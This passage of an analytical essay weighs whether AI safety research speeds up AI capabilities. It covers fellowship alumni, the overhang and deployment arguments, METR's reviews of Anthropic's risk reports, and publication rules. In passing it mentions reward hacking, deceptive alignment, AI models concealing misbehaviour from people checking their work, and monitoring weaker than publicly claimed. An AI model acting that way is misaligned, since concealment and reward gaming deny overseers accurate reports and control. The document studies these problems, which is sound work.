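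The more serious problem is that 54% of the alumni did not reply. The 72 who did imply a total of about 157, so about 85 did not. If those 85 had gone into capabilities work at ten times the reported rate, about 12 of them would be doing it, and the overall share would be about 8%. The programme has also grown to 446 alumni, nearly three times as many as the survey covered, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with MATS's co-director.

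A wider count had a similar result. One person reviewed the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. The estimate was quick and partly subjective, and some of these people may work in policy or support. It also leaves out safety team members, who can advance capabilities too, as the history of RLHF shows.

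Thirty extra researchers in a field of 5,000 would make little difference to the pace of AI. They would add 0.6% to the workforce, which would speed up progress by about 0.18%, or 16 hours a year, using Christiano's figure of 3% faster progress for 10% more people. This assumes that all 30 work on capabilities, that none would have done so otherwise and that they are of average ability. A recruit who went on to found a leading company would matter far more than the other 29.

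Safety training programmes also move people away from capabilities work. One MATS participant had left a job as a machine-learning engineer and thought staying would have made them a better engineer. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without the programme, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Surveying where people end up is not enough to determine how many of them safety training moved into capabilities work and how many it moved out.

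Career advice can have the same effect as training. A critic complained that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed engineering, product and IT support jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic on its job board, which people use to find work on pressing problems. The critic added that a visible safety team helps a company hire idealistic engineers for its other work. After the complaint, 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings.

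One reply was that safety researchers inside a company can watch what it does, influence colleagues over lunch and report recklessness to outsiders. The critic thought this would justify the jobs only if some researchers did report recklessness. Both sides accept that safety staff help a company's reputation, but they disagree about how much the staff restrain the company.

### Does interpretability teach capabilities researchers?

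A researcher can also recruit people without running a programme, by writing material they learn from. In a forum debate about what safety researchers should publish, one participant pointed out that university machine learning courses widely use the work of Chris Olah, a founder of interpretability research on neural networks, and said that anyone trying to build powerful AI as fast as possible would want to hire Olah.

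An opponent replied that courses use Olah's articles because they are interesting and well presented, and that most courses don't aim to produce good engineers. The opponent added that engineers learn more from advice on finding bugs and using software libraries. Another reader observed that most of the articles were about image models, which the articles had not improved, or an older type of network that transformers had replaced. The first participant answered that the basic ideas, such as simple features combining into more complex ones, also apply to language models.

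The two main opponents nearly bet on whether any of Olah's interpretability work would appear among the ten pieces that good engineers most often recommend. The participant who had raised the worry wanted odds of two to one, which makes sense for someone who puts the chance between a third and a half. The other put it at about 20%, so their estimates were not far apart. Nobody seems to have run the survey. Even a place in the top ten would not prove much, because without Olah's work engineers would probably have learned from another good explanation.

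### Safety that gets products to market

Investors and customers like safe products. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes, for prospective shareholders, the company's commitment to AI safety and a trust meant to hold the company to its public purpose. Neither the prospectus nor Goodfire's funding round shows how much investors would have put into AI anyway.

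Some safety researchers worry more about deployment. A company cannot sell a household robot that occasionally kills a baby. If safety researchers solve that problem, the company can sell the robot and use the money to build a more capable one. This is good if safety failures shrink gradually as research advances, but bad if systems seem safe up to some level of ability and then suddenly become dangerous, because the early successes will have funded the dangerous model and made its developer overconfident.

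Safety research can increase the risk of catastrophe if it leads a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose that releasing a system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and that safety research cuts this to 4%. Suppose also that the company will certainly release the safer version but would have held back the original with probability q. The expected risk is 4% with the research and (1 − q) × 10% without it, so the research increases the risk only if q is above 60%.

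Dai (2025) strengthens the argument in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* by separating problems that company leaders and policymakers can recognise from those they cannot. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while a problem they recognise remains unsolved. Solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the problems they haven't noticed. Dai concludes that work on recognisable problems may have little or negative value.

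Suppose that, in the model, hidden problems add another 6 percentage points of risk, which the research does not reduce. The risk is then 10% with the research and (1 − q) × 16% without it, so the research does harm if q is above 37.5%. Hidden problems make the argument stronger, but it still works only if the company is fairly likely to hold back without the research.

The weakest step is the assumption that companies would hold back an unsafe system. A commenter on Dai's post expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe, and cited Microsoft's release of Sydney as a warning. Both examples also assume that a company that holds back does so for good. If it would have waited just a year for someone else to fix the fault, the research takes away only a year of preparation.

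A 2026 forum post reaches a similarly gloomy conclusion from nearly the opposite argument. It argues that safety measures are expensive, so without regulation only cautious companies will adopt new ones. Those companies slow down and reckless ones overtake them, so the leading company ends up more reckless than if there had been less safety research. The author thinks the weakest premise is that caution slows a company down, and recommends spending more on policy work.

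This argument and Dai's cannot both apply to the same result, because even reckless companies will want a safety method that helps to sell products, and a method that is a burden won't hasten deployment. The 2026 argument is about methods like adversarial training, which reduce performance, while the worry about deployment is about methods like RLHF. Regulation that applied to every company would address the first problem, but it would address the second only if it also covered dangers that regulators had not yet recognised.

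### One paper or a whole field?

Hendrycks's definition of a capability externality leaves out all these effects. He considers the commercial effect very small, though he gives no estimate. He also argues that any discussion of existential risk draws attention to AI, so a critic who objects to safety research for drawing attention would, to be consistent, have to keep the risk secret. People could also object that almost any safety measure creates a false sense of security, and safety engineers in other industries rightly don't stop work for that reason.

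The reply refutes a rule against all work that draws attention, but it doesn't refute weighing the attention against the benefit, as the difference rule does with capability gains. Someone who does this could support publishing METR's data and still regret the choice of headline graph. Hendrycks's claim about size is better supported for recruits, where the available figures imply an effect of hours a year, than for the founding of companies, where nobody has a figure.

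Most of these effects also follow from decisions that a paper's authors don't make. Fellowship organisers choose whom to train, and companies choose how to launch their products. Christiano makes this point about ChatGPT. He thinks critics should resist companies' deliberate efforts to create hype, rather than the safety research that makes products more viable. His example of good behaviour is Anthropic, which trained a very similar chatbot well before ChatGPT and used it for research without publicity, even though it believed a demonstration would help it raise money.

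This kind of restraint works only while competitors show it too. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the excitement, because OpenAI launched its own chatbot. Christiano admits that OpenAI may not have intended the hype, but he thinks hype was likely enough that the company evidently wasn't trying hard to avoid it.

Deployment is the effect best suited to assessing a single paper, because a reviewer can ask which product a fault is holding back and whether the paper's method would fix it. A method that halves a model's false claims will probably increase sales, because customers already complain about them, but a method for detecting deception that no customer has noticed probably won't.

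## Can a capability gain from safety research reduce risk?

The difference rule subtracts a paper's capability gain because faster AI progress usually leaves less time to prepare. Christiano thinks the deduction should be smaller for some gains and perhaps zero for a few. In his view, an early gain can make later progress less abrupt, favour kinds of AI that people understand better, and show governments what is coming. Other researchers add that safety researchers need capable models to study.

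### Overhang

An overhang is capability that developers could reach quickly but have not yet used. The argument from overhang has three premises:

1. If safety researchers avoid a useful method, developers will adopt it later anyway.
2. By then developers will have more money and computing power, so the method will improve AI more abruptly.
3. A day of preparation is worth more when AI is close to being dangerous than it is now.

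Conclusion: using the method now loses some time today, but it slows progress later, when time is worth more.

Christiano argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a faster change. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) makes the same argument about language model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step. Christiano was concerned about companies spending billions on larger models and only millions on agents, because a little extra money could then improve AI a great deal.

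He guessed that bringing AI forward by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he found anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. If g is the number of days given back and v is the value of a later day compared with one now, then

value of a one-day speed-up = g × v − 1

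With his guesses, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the speed-up has no net effect. He thought the value of time for policymakers was rising faster than that, which would make the result positive. If nothing is given back, the speed-up loses a full day whatever v is.

Not every kind of progress can give back half a day for each day gained. If every part of AI development moved forward by a day, powerful AI would arrive exactly one day sooner, so the amounts given back, weighted by each part's share of progress, must average zero. Christiano put software above zero and computing hardware well below it. If algorithms supply 55% of progress, as the figures of Ho and colleagues imply, and give back half a day, hardware must give back about −0.6 days, meaning that an early gain in hardware also speeds up later progress. If algorithms came to supply 80% of progress and the hardware figure stayed the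 same, algorithms would give back only 0.15 days. A later day would have to be worth between six and seven present ones for an early gain in algorithms to break even.

Kaplan's statement that most of the recent growth in capabilities came from algorithms therefore weakens the case for welcoming algorithmic gains. Agents are also no longer neglected, so improving them now probably brings less benefit than it would have in 2023.

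Ideas are not the only limit on progress, however, because researchers need computing power to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computing^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computing power makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI will also buy them more computing power for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, testing an idea from a safety paper uses computing power that could have gone to other ideas, so the paper's side effect is smaller than it looks. This makes side effects less worrying, but it isn't a reason to welcome them.

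Reasoning models are the best recent case of overhang, because AI progress sped up in 2024 at roughly the time they appeared, as Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports. Anthropic's figures show how much training after pretraining can add. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index.

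These results support the premise that a neglected method can produce a sudden gain. They don't support the claim that progress then slows, since METR found that Anthropic's progress has sped up further. Christiano knew of the objection that early gains build momentum. He thought the previous ten years were evidence against it but did not consider the question settled.

### Better models to study

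Another argument is that safety researchers need stronger models to work on:

1. Most useful safety work requires models close to the dangerous kind, because weaker ones don't fail in realistic ways.
2. A capability gain makes such models available sooner.

Conclusion: a capability gain makes safety research more productive.

Christiano accepts the premise about useful work. He expects most of the effective research to happen when people can study systems that show interesting forms of reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developer wanted) and deceptive alignment (behaving well in training while pursuing other aims).

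But a capability gain usually makes dangerous models arrive sooner too. Suppose models worth studying arrive in month 12 and dangerous ones in month 24, and each month of safety research produces one unit of progress before month 12 and two units after it. The table shows what happens if a gain changes one or both dates.

| Models worth studying arrive | Dangerous models arrive | Total safety progress |
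|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 + 24 = 36 |
| Month 10 | Month 22 | 10 + 24 = 34 |
| Month 10 | Month 23 | 10 + 26 = 36 |
| Month 10 | Month 24 | 10 + 28 = 38 |

Bringing both dates forward by two months loses two units. A capability gain helps only if it lengthens the period in which researchers can study realistic models before dangerous ones exist. In this example, it must bring dangerous models forward by less than half as much as realistic ones.

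Christiano does not favour scaling up faster to study risks sooner, and he thinks researchers tend to overvalue being the first to solve an easy problem. Until stronger models arrive, he recommends research that works at the current scale and experiments that would detect problems earlier.

Hendrycks and Mazeika go further, arguing that early work has its own advantage. They cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They give the example of the Internet, whose first protocols ignored security and which still has security problems as a result. They also argue that people in a crisis use whatever ideas are available, so a safety method has to be ready beforehand. Their evidence comes from older technologies, and AI developers replace their models every few months, so an early mistake in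 AI may be easier to correct. But their point about crises is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a day of research now is worth little.

The history of RLHF is also evidence against the premise that useful safety research needs nearly dangerous models. Researchers developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots five years before ChatGPT. Weak models can also show simple versions of misalignment. For example, OpenAI's 2019 summariser learned to copy whole sentences.

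Research on deliberate concealment by AI models probably did have to wait for better models, because a model presumably has to be fairly capable before it can recognise that people are checking its work and plan around them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) dates studies of AI systems that try to hide misbehaviour from about 2024.

Anthropic's interpretability team already investigates real incidents in which Claude misbehaved. A further capability gain would give researchers inside the leading companies stronger models to study, but they no longer have to wait for realistic failures. Outside researchers may still lack examples of such failures, but supervised access would solve that without making any model more capable.

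### AI systems as safety researchers

Stronger models could also do some of the safety research. If AI speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work, faster progress might not leave safety further behind.

There is good evidence that AI speeds up capabilities research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation in which METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the company's current acceleration. Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for growth in computing power for research. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR's central estimate is twofold, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including models from other companies lowers the central estimate to 1.4.

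Much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which safety research often lacks. Chan and colleagues suggest this may make safety research harder to speed up. A researcher can usually see whether a new training method lowers a model's error, but if the model hides its misbehaviour, a better safety score may not mean the model is safer. They also note that there is little data on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams, and recommend that companies find out through tests and staff surveys. No company seems to have published such a comparison.

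Whether a capability gain from safety research can reduce risk will partly depend on how companies divide their computing power. Suppose AI doubles the effective labour of both safety and capabilities teams, but the company doubles computing power for experiments only for the capabilities teams. On Greenblatt's formula, capabilities research then runs twice as fast and safety research 1.46 times as fast. Each unit of capability progress comes with 27% less safety progress than before, even though AI increases both teams' effective labour equally.

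Governments may not speed up at all. Chan and colleagues note that societies already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, but add that rapid progress could draw more attention to the problem. Christiano recognised that AI assistance also has two opposite effects on the overhang argument. It makes an extra day later on more valuable, because AI systems will be doing much of the work, but it also makes that day harder to gain by speeding up now.

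AI-assisted research is therefore a reason to welcome a capability gain only if safety work benefits at least as much as capabilities work. The limited evidence suggests that it benefits less. Companies could change this by giving safety teams more computing power, which would help even without a new capability gain.

### Steering developers towards safer systems

A capability gain can affect which kind of AI developers build as well as when they build it:

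1. At a given level of capability, some kinds of AI are easier to understand or control than others.
2. Developers mostly build whatever performs best.
3. Safety research can make a safer kind perform better.

Conclusion: a capability gain for the safer kind can reduce risk even if powerful AI arrives sooner.

Christiano's example was again language model agents. Agents such as AutoGPT, an early example, break a goal into steps that people can read and would probably approve of. Better agents also let developers reach a given level of capability with a weaker underlying model. Christiano considers deceptive alignment less likely in weaker models, so he thought systems would be safer the more they relied on readable steps. He tentatively guessed that progress on agents was good on balance, but he discouraged people from speeding it up for the sake of safety because capabilities researchers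 were already looking for the same improvements.

He also thought agents might become about as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. A commenter disagreed, expecting developers to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which would lead models to absorb the planning that Christiano hoped to keep visible. The commenter was mostly right. Developers did build agents, but they also used reinforcement learning heavily on the models inside them, and Chan and colleagues now list reward hacking as one reason AI systems may make errors in research. A steering argument can fail even when its starting point is sound, because developers may adopt the useful part of a safer design without the part that made it safer.

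Interpretability is a more promising case because its tools could apply to many designs. In the forum debate about publishing, one participant would rather have AI six months sooner with tools that let everyone easily inspect their models than six months later without them. An opponent replied that a system made from understandable parts can still be impossible to understand as a whole.

At the exchange rate from Gan's model, 0.084 for each month saved, a six-month speed-up comes to about 0.5, so the tools would have to remove around 40% of all later hazard to offset it. That is a high standard, but not an absurd one if companies really used the tools to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

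Restrictions can also steer developers. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. Companies would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan replied that limiting pretraining alone could encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks. If so, a safety method that also improves pretraining may have a less harmful side effect than one that improves reinforcement learning. Capability tests on the finished models would not show this difference.

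### Early warning

The last argument concerns research that reveals what models can already do:

1. Companies and governments often underestimate AI systems, and so take too few precautions.
2. Evidence of dangerous abilities affects their precautions more than it affects the pace of progress.

Conclusion: publishing this evidence reduces risk even if it also helps or encourages developers.

Evaluators may have to improve an agent to find out what its underlying model can do, so safety research can produce capability gains. Christiano thought that people working on language models already knew roughly how good the models were, so the evidence would mainly inform outsiders. He also expected the extra enthusiasm to speed up AI development only a little. He made what he called a wild guess that sharing such information would do 5 to 10 times as much good as harm, and he believed that realistic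 improvements in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent.

Events in 2026 support the premise that even well-informed people underestimate AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anyone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed. Including Anthropic's unreleased models made the acceleration clear, and many people then revised their forecasts.

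The warning may not have come early enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

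Many safety policies rely on better warnings than this. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and under plans of this kind, a company is supposed to act if a model crosses some threshold. Open Philanthropy has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to fill the role these plans give them.

Disclosure can also help competitors. One critic of greater transparency argued that publishing internal measurements would point other companies towards the right research and help them raise money. How much it helps them depends on what a company publishes. Anthropic has started reporting how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. A rival would learn little about training a better model from these figures, though investors might like them. The evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment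 was more sensitive.

Early warning is the strongest of the five arguments for safety research, because it can work without making any model more capable. But it only applies to gains that reveal an ability models already have. If a training method gives models a new ability, testing will show what has changed, but the developer could have avoided the danger by not using the method.

### When a gain is worth having

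The overhang calculation can include the other benefits if B stands for everything a paper achieves through steering, early warning or better research, measured in days of present preparation:

value of a one-day speed-up = g × v − 1 + B

The speed-up from early work on RLHF may well have been a net benefit. Christiano points out that few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018, so a week lost then did not matter much. If RLHF took away one day in 2018 and gave back half a day later, and a later day was worth five 2018 days, the net gain was 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 days in 2018 terms, before counting any other benefit.

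For a new algorithm published now, g is probably smaller, and v may be smaller too because powerful AI is closer. With g at 0.15 and v at 2, the first two terms come to −0.7. For each day it saves, the paper would need to do as much good in other ways as the whole field's preparation does in about 17 hours. A few papers might manage that. For steering, developers would have to adopt the safer design, and it would have to stay safer as they scaled it up. For early warning, someone with the power to slow down or add safeguards would have to learn something new and act on it before competitors used the same information.

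## Who is in a position to judge a paper's side effects?

A good judge of a paper's capability side effects would know what the leading developers already have, gain nothing from the verdict, and be able to act before the paper came out. No candidate meets all three conditions.

| Judge | Knowledge | Interest in the outcome | When they can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Know the method best, but rarely know what companies do in private | Their careers depend on publishing | At any time |
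| Peer reviewers | Know the published research | Usually small | Often after the paper is online |
| Funders | Know the proposal, not the results | Want their projects to succeed | Before the work begins |
| Company insiders | Know what works at scale in their own company | Their employer profits from the idea | Before publication, for their company's papers |
| Outside evaluators with confidential access | Can see some private methods and results | Depend on companies for access | Before publication, if someone consults them |

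### Authors, reviewers and funders

Authors choose which capability tests to run. A team that wants to show no capability gains can run one small benchmark and truthfully report no significant change. Some researchers have assessed their own work candidly on x-risk sheets, but only because they chose to.

Reviewers have less reason than authors to want a particular answer, and they can ask for a missing benchmark. They usually can't tell whether a leading developer solved the same problem a year ago. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains why academics, who do much of the reviewing, are so far from the frontier. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Reviewers also tend to see a paper late, since many machine-learning researchers post papers online before or during review.

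Funders can act before there is anything to leak, which matters because a research programme may be hard to stop later. A commenter on *When is AI safety research harmful* thought that stopping a programme was often harder than starting one. Once people earn a living from the work, it can be very hard to stop, especially if impartial outsiders can't evaluate it. Others argue that safety research of uncertain value should continue for now, because they think stopping is easier than starting.

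But funders can learn little from a proposal about side effects that nobody expects. A funder who had asked around about learning from human feedback before 2017 would have heard that it was impractical. Funders could partly fix this by paying in stages and asking for a controlled capability comparison before each renewal.

### People inside the companies

Christiano complained that people in the safety community who discuss capability side effects often don't know the facts and tend to overestimate the importance of their own community's research. He had a point, since many of the figures in the argument about ChatGPT were guesses by people outside the companies. But he was not a neutral judge, because he was defending a line of research he had helped to start.

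Someone inside a leading company may know that an idea stops working in large training runs, or that colleagues tried it and gave up. Outsiders seldom hear about such failures. But insiders mostly know about their own company, so an Anthropic employee can say whether Anthropic uses a method but not whether OpenAI does.

Commercial interest can push insiders to judge a profitable method safe enough to use but too dangerous to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, accepts that some safety results could speed up other developers and that withholding them may be right. But it adds that the motive isn't always altruistic, because the company may want the capability gain for itself. One check on a company's sincerity is whether it also keeps the method out of its own next model.

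Companies already judge papers before publication. The post cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former employees said the company was especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. An Anthropic researcher described a more generous policy that weighed the benefits of publishing against the risk of misuse and the commercial cost, and leaned towards publishing. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

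These accounts are few and mostly anonymous, and the post's author calls parts of the post speculative. If they are accurate, the same reviewers are protecting the public, the company's lead and its reputation. An outsider who learns that a paper was held back can't tell which of these was the reason. Something similar happens with self-driving cars. In an interview study described in the post, people in the industry said companies were reluctant to share crash data because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

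### Outside evaluators with confidential access

An outsider who can see a company's secrets could have much of an insider's knowledge and less of the commercial interest. METR has come closest to this role. It reviews companies' claims about their own models rather than research papers, but its reviews show how much a verdict can change with access.

Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and kept a fuller version for internal use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They ran no experiments, but reading examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's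 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the same report's section on AI's contribution to research also changed between versions. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version would probably have assumed a figure further below two.

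In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is independent enough to be one. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the legal standards for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from such work. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes, so an evaluator who wants to keep that access has a reason not to cause too much trouble.

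METR has sometimes criticized Anthropic anyway. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the report of February 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR took no payment for its later assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, though Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The terms have also improved. Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it redacted nothing. Under an arrangement announced five days before that review appeared, six METR staff have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company can't veto their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

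Gyges's complaint about staffing is harder to answer. The acceleration assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks to study one question at one company. If one person could judge a paper in two days, the same effort would cover about 70 papers.

Outsiders also have to take such verdicts on trust. METR could disclose where Anthropic had redacted its assessment and whether a conclusion depended on the missing evidence, but not what the evidence was. METR acknowledged that this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards based on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so an evaluator who "verifies" a company's claim is mostly giving an opinion.

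This objection is weaker for capability side effects, because anyone can check a controlled comparison on public benchmarks. Evaluators need secret evidence only to learn what the leading developers already have. An evaluator who works with several companies could judge this better than any one company's staff. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so rivals will sometimes let the same outsider examine them. But that pilot concerned misbehaving AI agents, and companies may guard their training methods more closely.

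### A trusted intermediary

In a forum discussion about unpublished safety work, one participant pointed out that scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check) is also quite useful for capabilities, so companies probably don't want to publish it by default. Another participant suggested that a trusted intermediary could help decide which details of such research are safe to share, but wasn't sure anyone could separate the safety details from the rest.

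Nobody in the discussion worked out how this would operate. A team could send its draft to the intermediary, which would compare each part with what it knows about the leading developers' methods. If all of them already use a technique, publishing it could produce only a catch-up gain. If none of them does and the technique raises general scores, the intermediary could ask the team to leave it out or share it only with other safety teams. With Goodfire's work on false claims, the intermediary might have approved publishing the evidence that probes can detect them, but held back the recipe that made the training signal so cheap.

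The intermediary's decisions would reveal information. If it cleared a technique because everyone already had it, the authors would learn what their competitors use, while a decision to hold a technique back would suggest that the idea was both new and valuable. The intermediary could refuse to give reasons, but then authors would have to accept unexplained rulings about their work, the sort of opaque judgement that Cotra criticises.

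The nearest existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up in 2023 partly to share safety information. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a March 2025 agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The agreement doesn't appear to cover methods for making models safer, and it is unclear how binding it is. It is also between companies, so a university team with a worrying result would need somewhere else to take it.

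The post also suggests that auditors could examine companies' unpublished safety research under confidentiality agreements and certify the companies that share enough of it. An intermediary with both jobs would be accountable for suppressing good work as well as for letting harmful work through.

### The unilateralist's curse

A careful intermediary can restrain only the teams that consult it, and one team that doesn't can be enough to undo that restraint. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several people could each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on a private estimate of whether it would do good, the most optimistic person decides for all of them. This unilateralist's curse occurs even if everyone is unselfish and nobody's estimates are biased.

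If N teams could each publish a harmful result, and each has an independent chance p of wrongly judging it safe, the probability that at least one publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five teams each have a 20% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful result, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one team releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. The chance would be lower if the teams tended to make the same mistakes, and 20% if they always erred together.

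In one of their examples, the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and lead to an enormously powerful bomb. He correctly guessed that other scientists could discover the same thing, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this started Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

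Bostrom and colleagues describe several remedies. In the simplest, the teams share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This often fails for dangerous research, because the dispute may be over whether to share that evidence.

Teams that can't talk to each other can still allow for the curse. Before publishing, each team asks how good the result would be if every other team had decided against publishing it, since only then does its own decision make a difference. This amounts to publishing only if its estimate exceeds some threshold above zero. In one example, the right threshold is 0.54 times the typical error for two teams and 1 times the typical error for four. If four teams publish whenever their estimate is positive, a harmful result with a true value of −1 on the same scale is published about 50% of the time. With the threshold at 1, it is published about 9% of the time,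 while a good result with a value of +1 is still published 94% of the time.

The other approach is for each team to keep its own opinion but let the group decide. The team could follow existing rules, such as the screening that a group of scientific journals adopted after two studies that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons. It could also go by a vote, or an honest guess at how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

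The opposite danger arises when every member of a group must agree, because one overcautious member can block something good, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. The table shows both errors for five teams, assuming each has an independent 20% chance of misjudging a result in either direction.

| Rule | Harmful result gets out | Good result held back |
|---|---|---|
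| Any team can publish | 67% | 0.03% |
| One chosen team decides | 20% | 20% |
| Majority vote | 6% | 6% |
| Any team can veto | 0.03% | 67% |

Academic AI research mostly works like the top row, since anyone can post a paper and whoever publishes first gets the credit. A company that requires several approvals is closer to the bottom row. If a researcher there has to convince three colleagues, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a good paper, about half of the good papers will be blocked.

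A majority vote does best here if both errors are equally bad, but someone has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting the vote to those able to act may skew it, because people who thought the project harmful may never have acquired the ability. Under that limit, a safety researcher who had avoided a topic because of its side effects would have no say over results in it. Including everyone affected by a result would be fairer, but is hardly possible without disclosing it.

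Deferring to the group can also prevent good actions. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, and whose colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against the leak. But they note that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also suggest that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good in earlier centuries by offsetting scholars' strong deference. Modern science rewards originality and being first, so the curse is probably a greater danger now.

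### Do judges agree with one another?

Voting improves on individual judgement only if the judges are right more often than not and don't all make the same mistakes. If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If each is right half the time, the vote is no better than a coin toss.

No one seems to have published a study in which several people rated the same papers for their capability side effects. In the nearest evidence, the *TASTE* experiment, experienced researchers at first agreed on which of two safety proposals was better little more often than chance. People with access to secret evidence can disagree too. Brinsa notes that the METR team was not unanimous about how much Anthropic had sped up, and that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR wrote that much of the redacted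 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A study of how closely judges agree would be cheap to run. Organisers could give the same 50 papers to academics, company researchers and outside evaluators, ask each person separately how many days each paper would speed up AI progress, then ask again after a discussion. Including older papers would allow a rough check of the estimates against what happened.

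Judges in such a study would probably agree more on some questions than on others. The authors can measure whether a method raises benchmark scores, and an evaluator with access can look up whether a leading developer already uses it. On other questions, the judges would be relying on their views about how AI progress works, and differences in such views were much of the reason Christiano and Habryka disagreed about ChatGPT.

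## Should safety research with capability side effects be withheld?

At least two organisations have published rules for withholding their own research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, did so in 2018, and Conjecture, a London company, did so in 2022.

### MIRI's rule

Under MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" rule, results stayed inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Soares, who then led MIRI, explained the reasons in its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios described the rule as the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about open publication.

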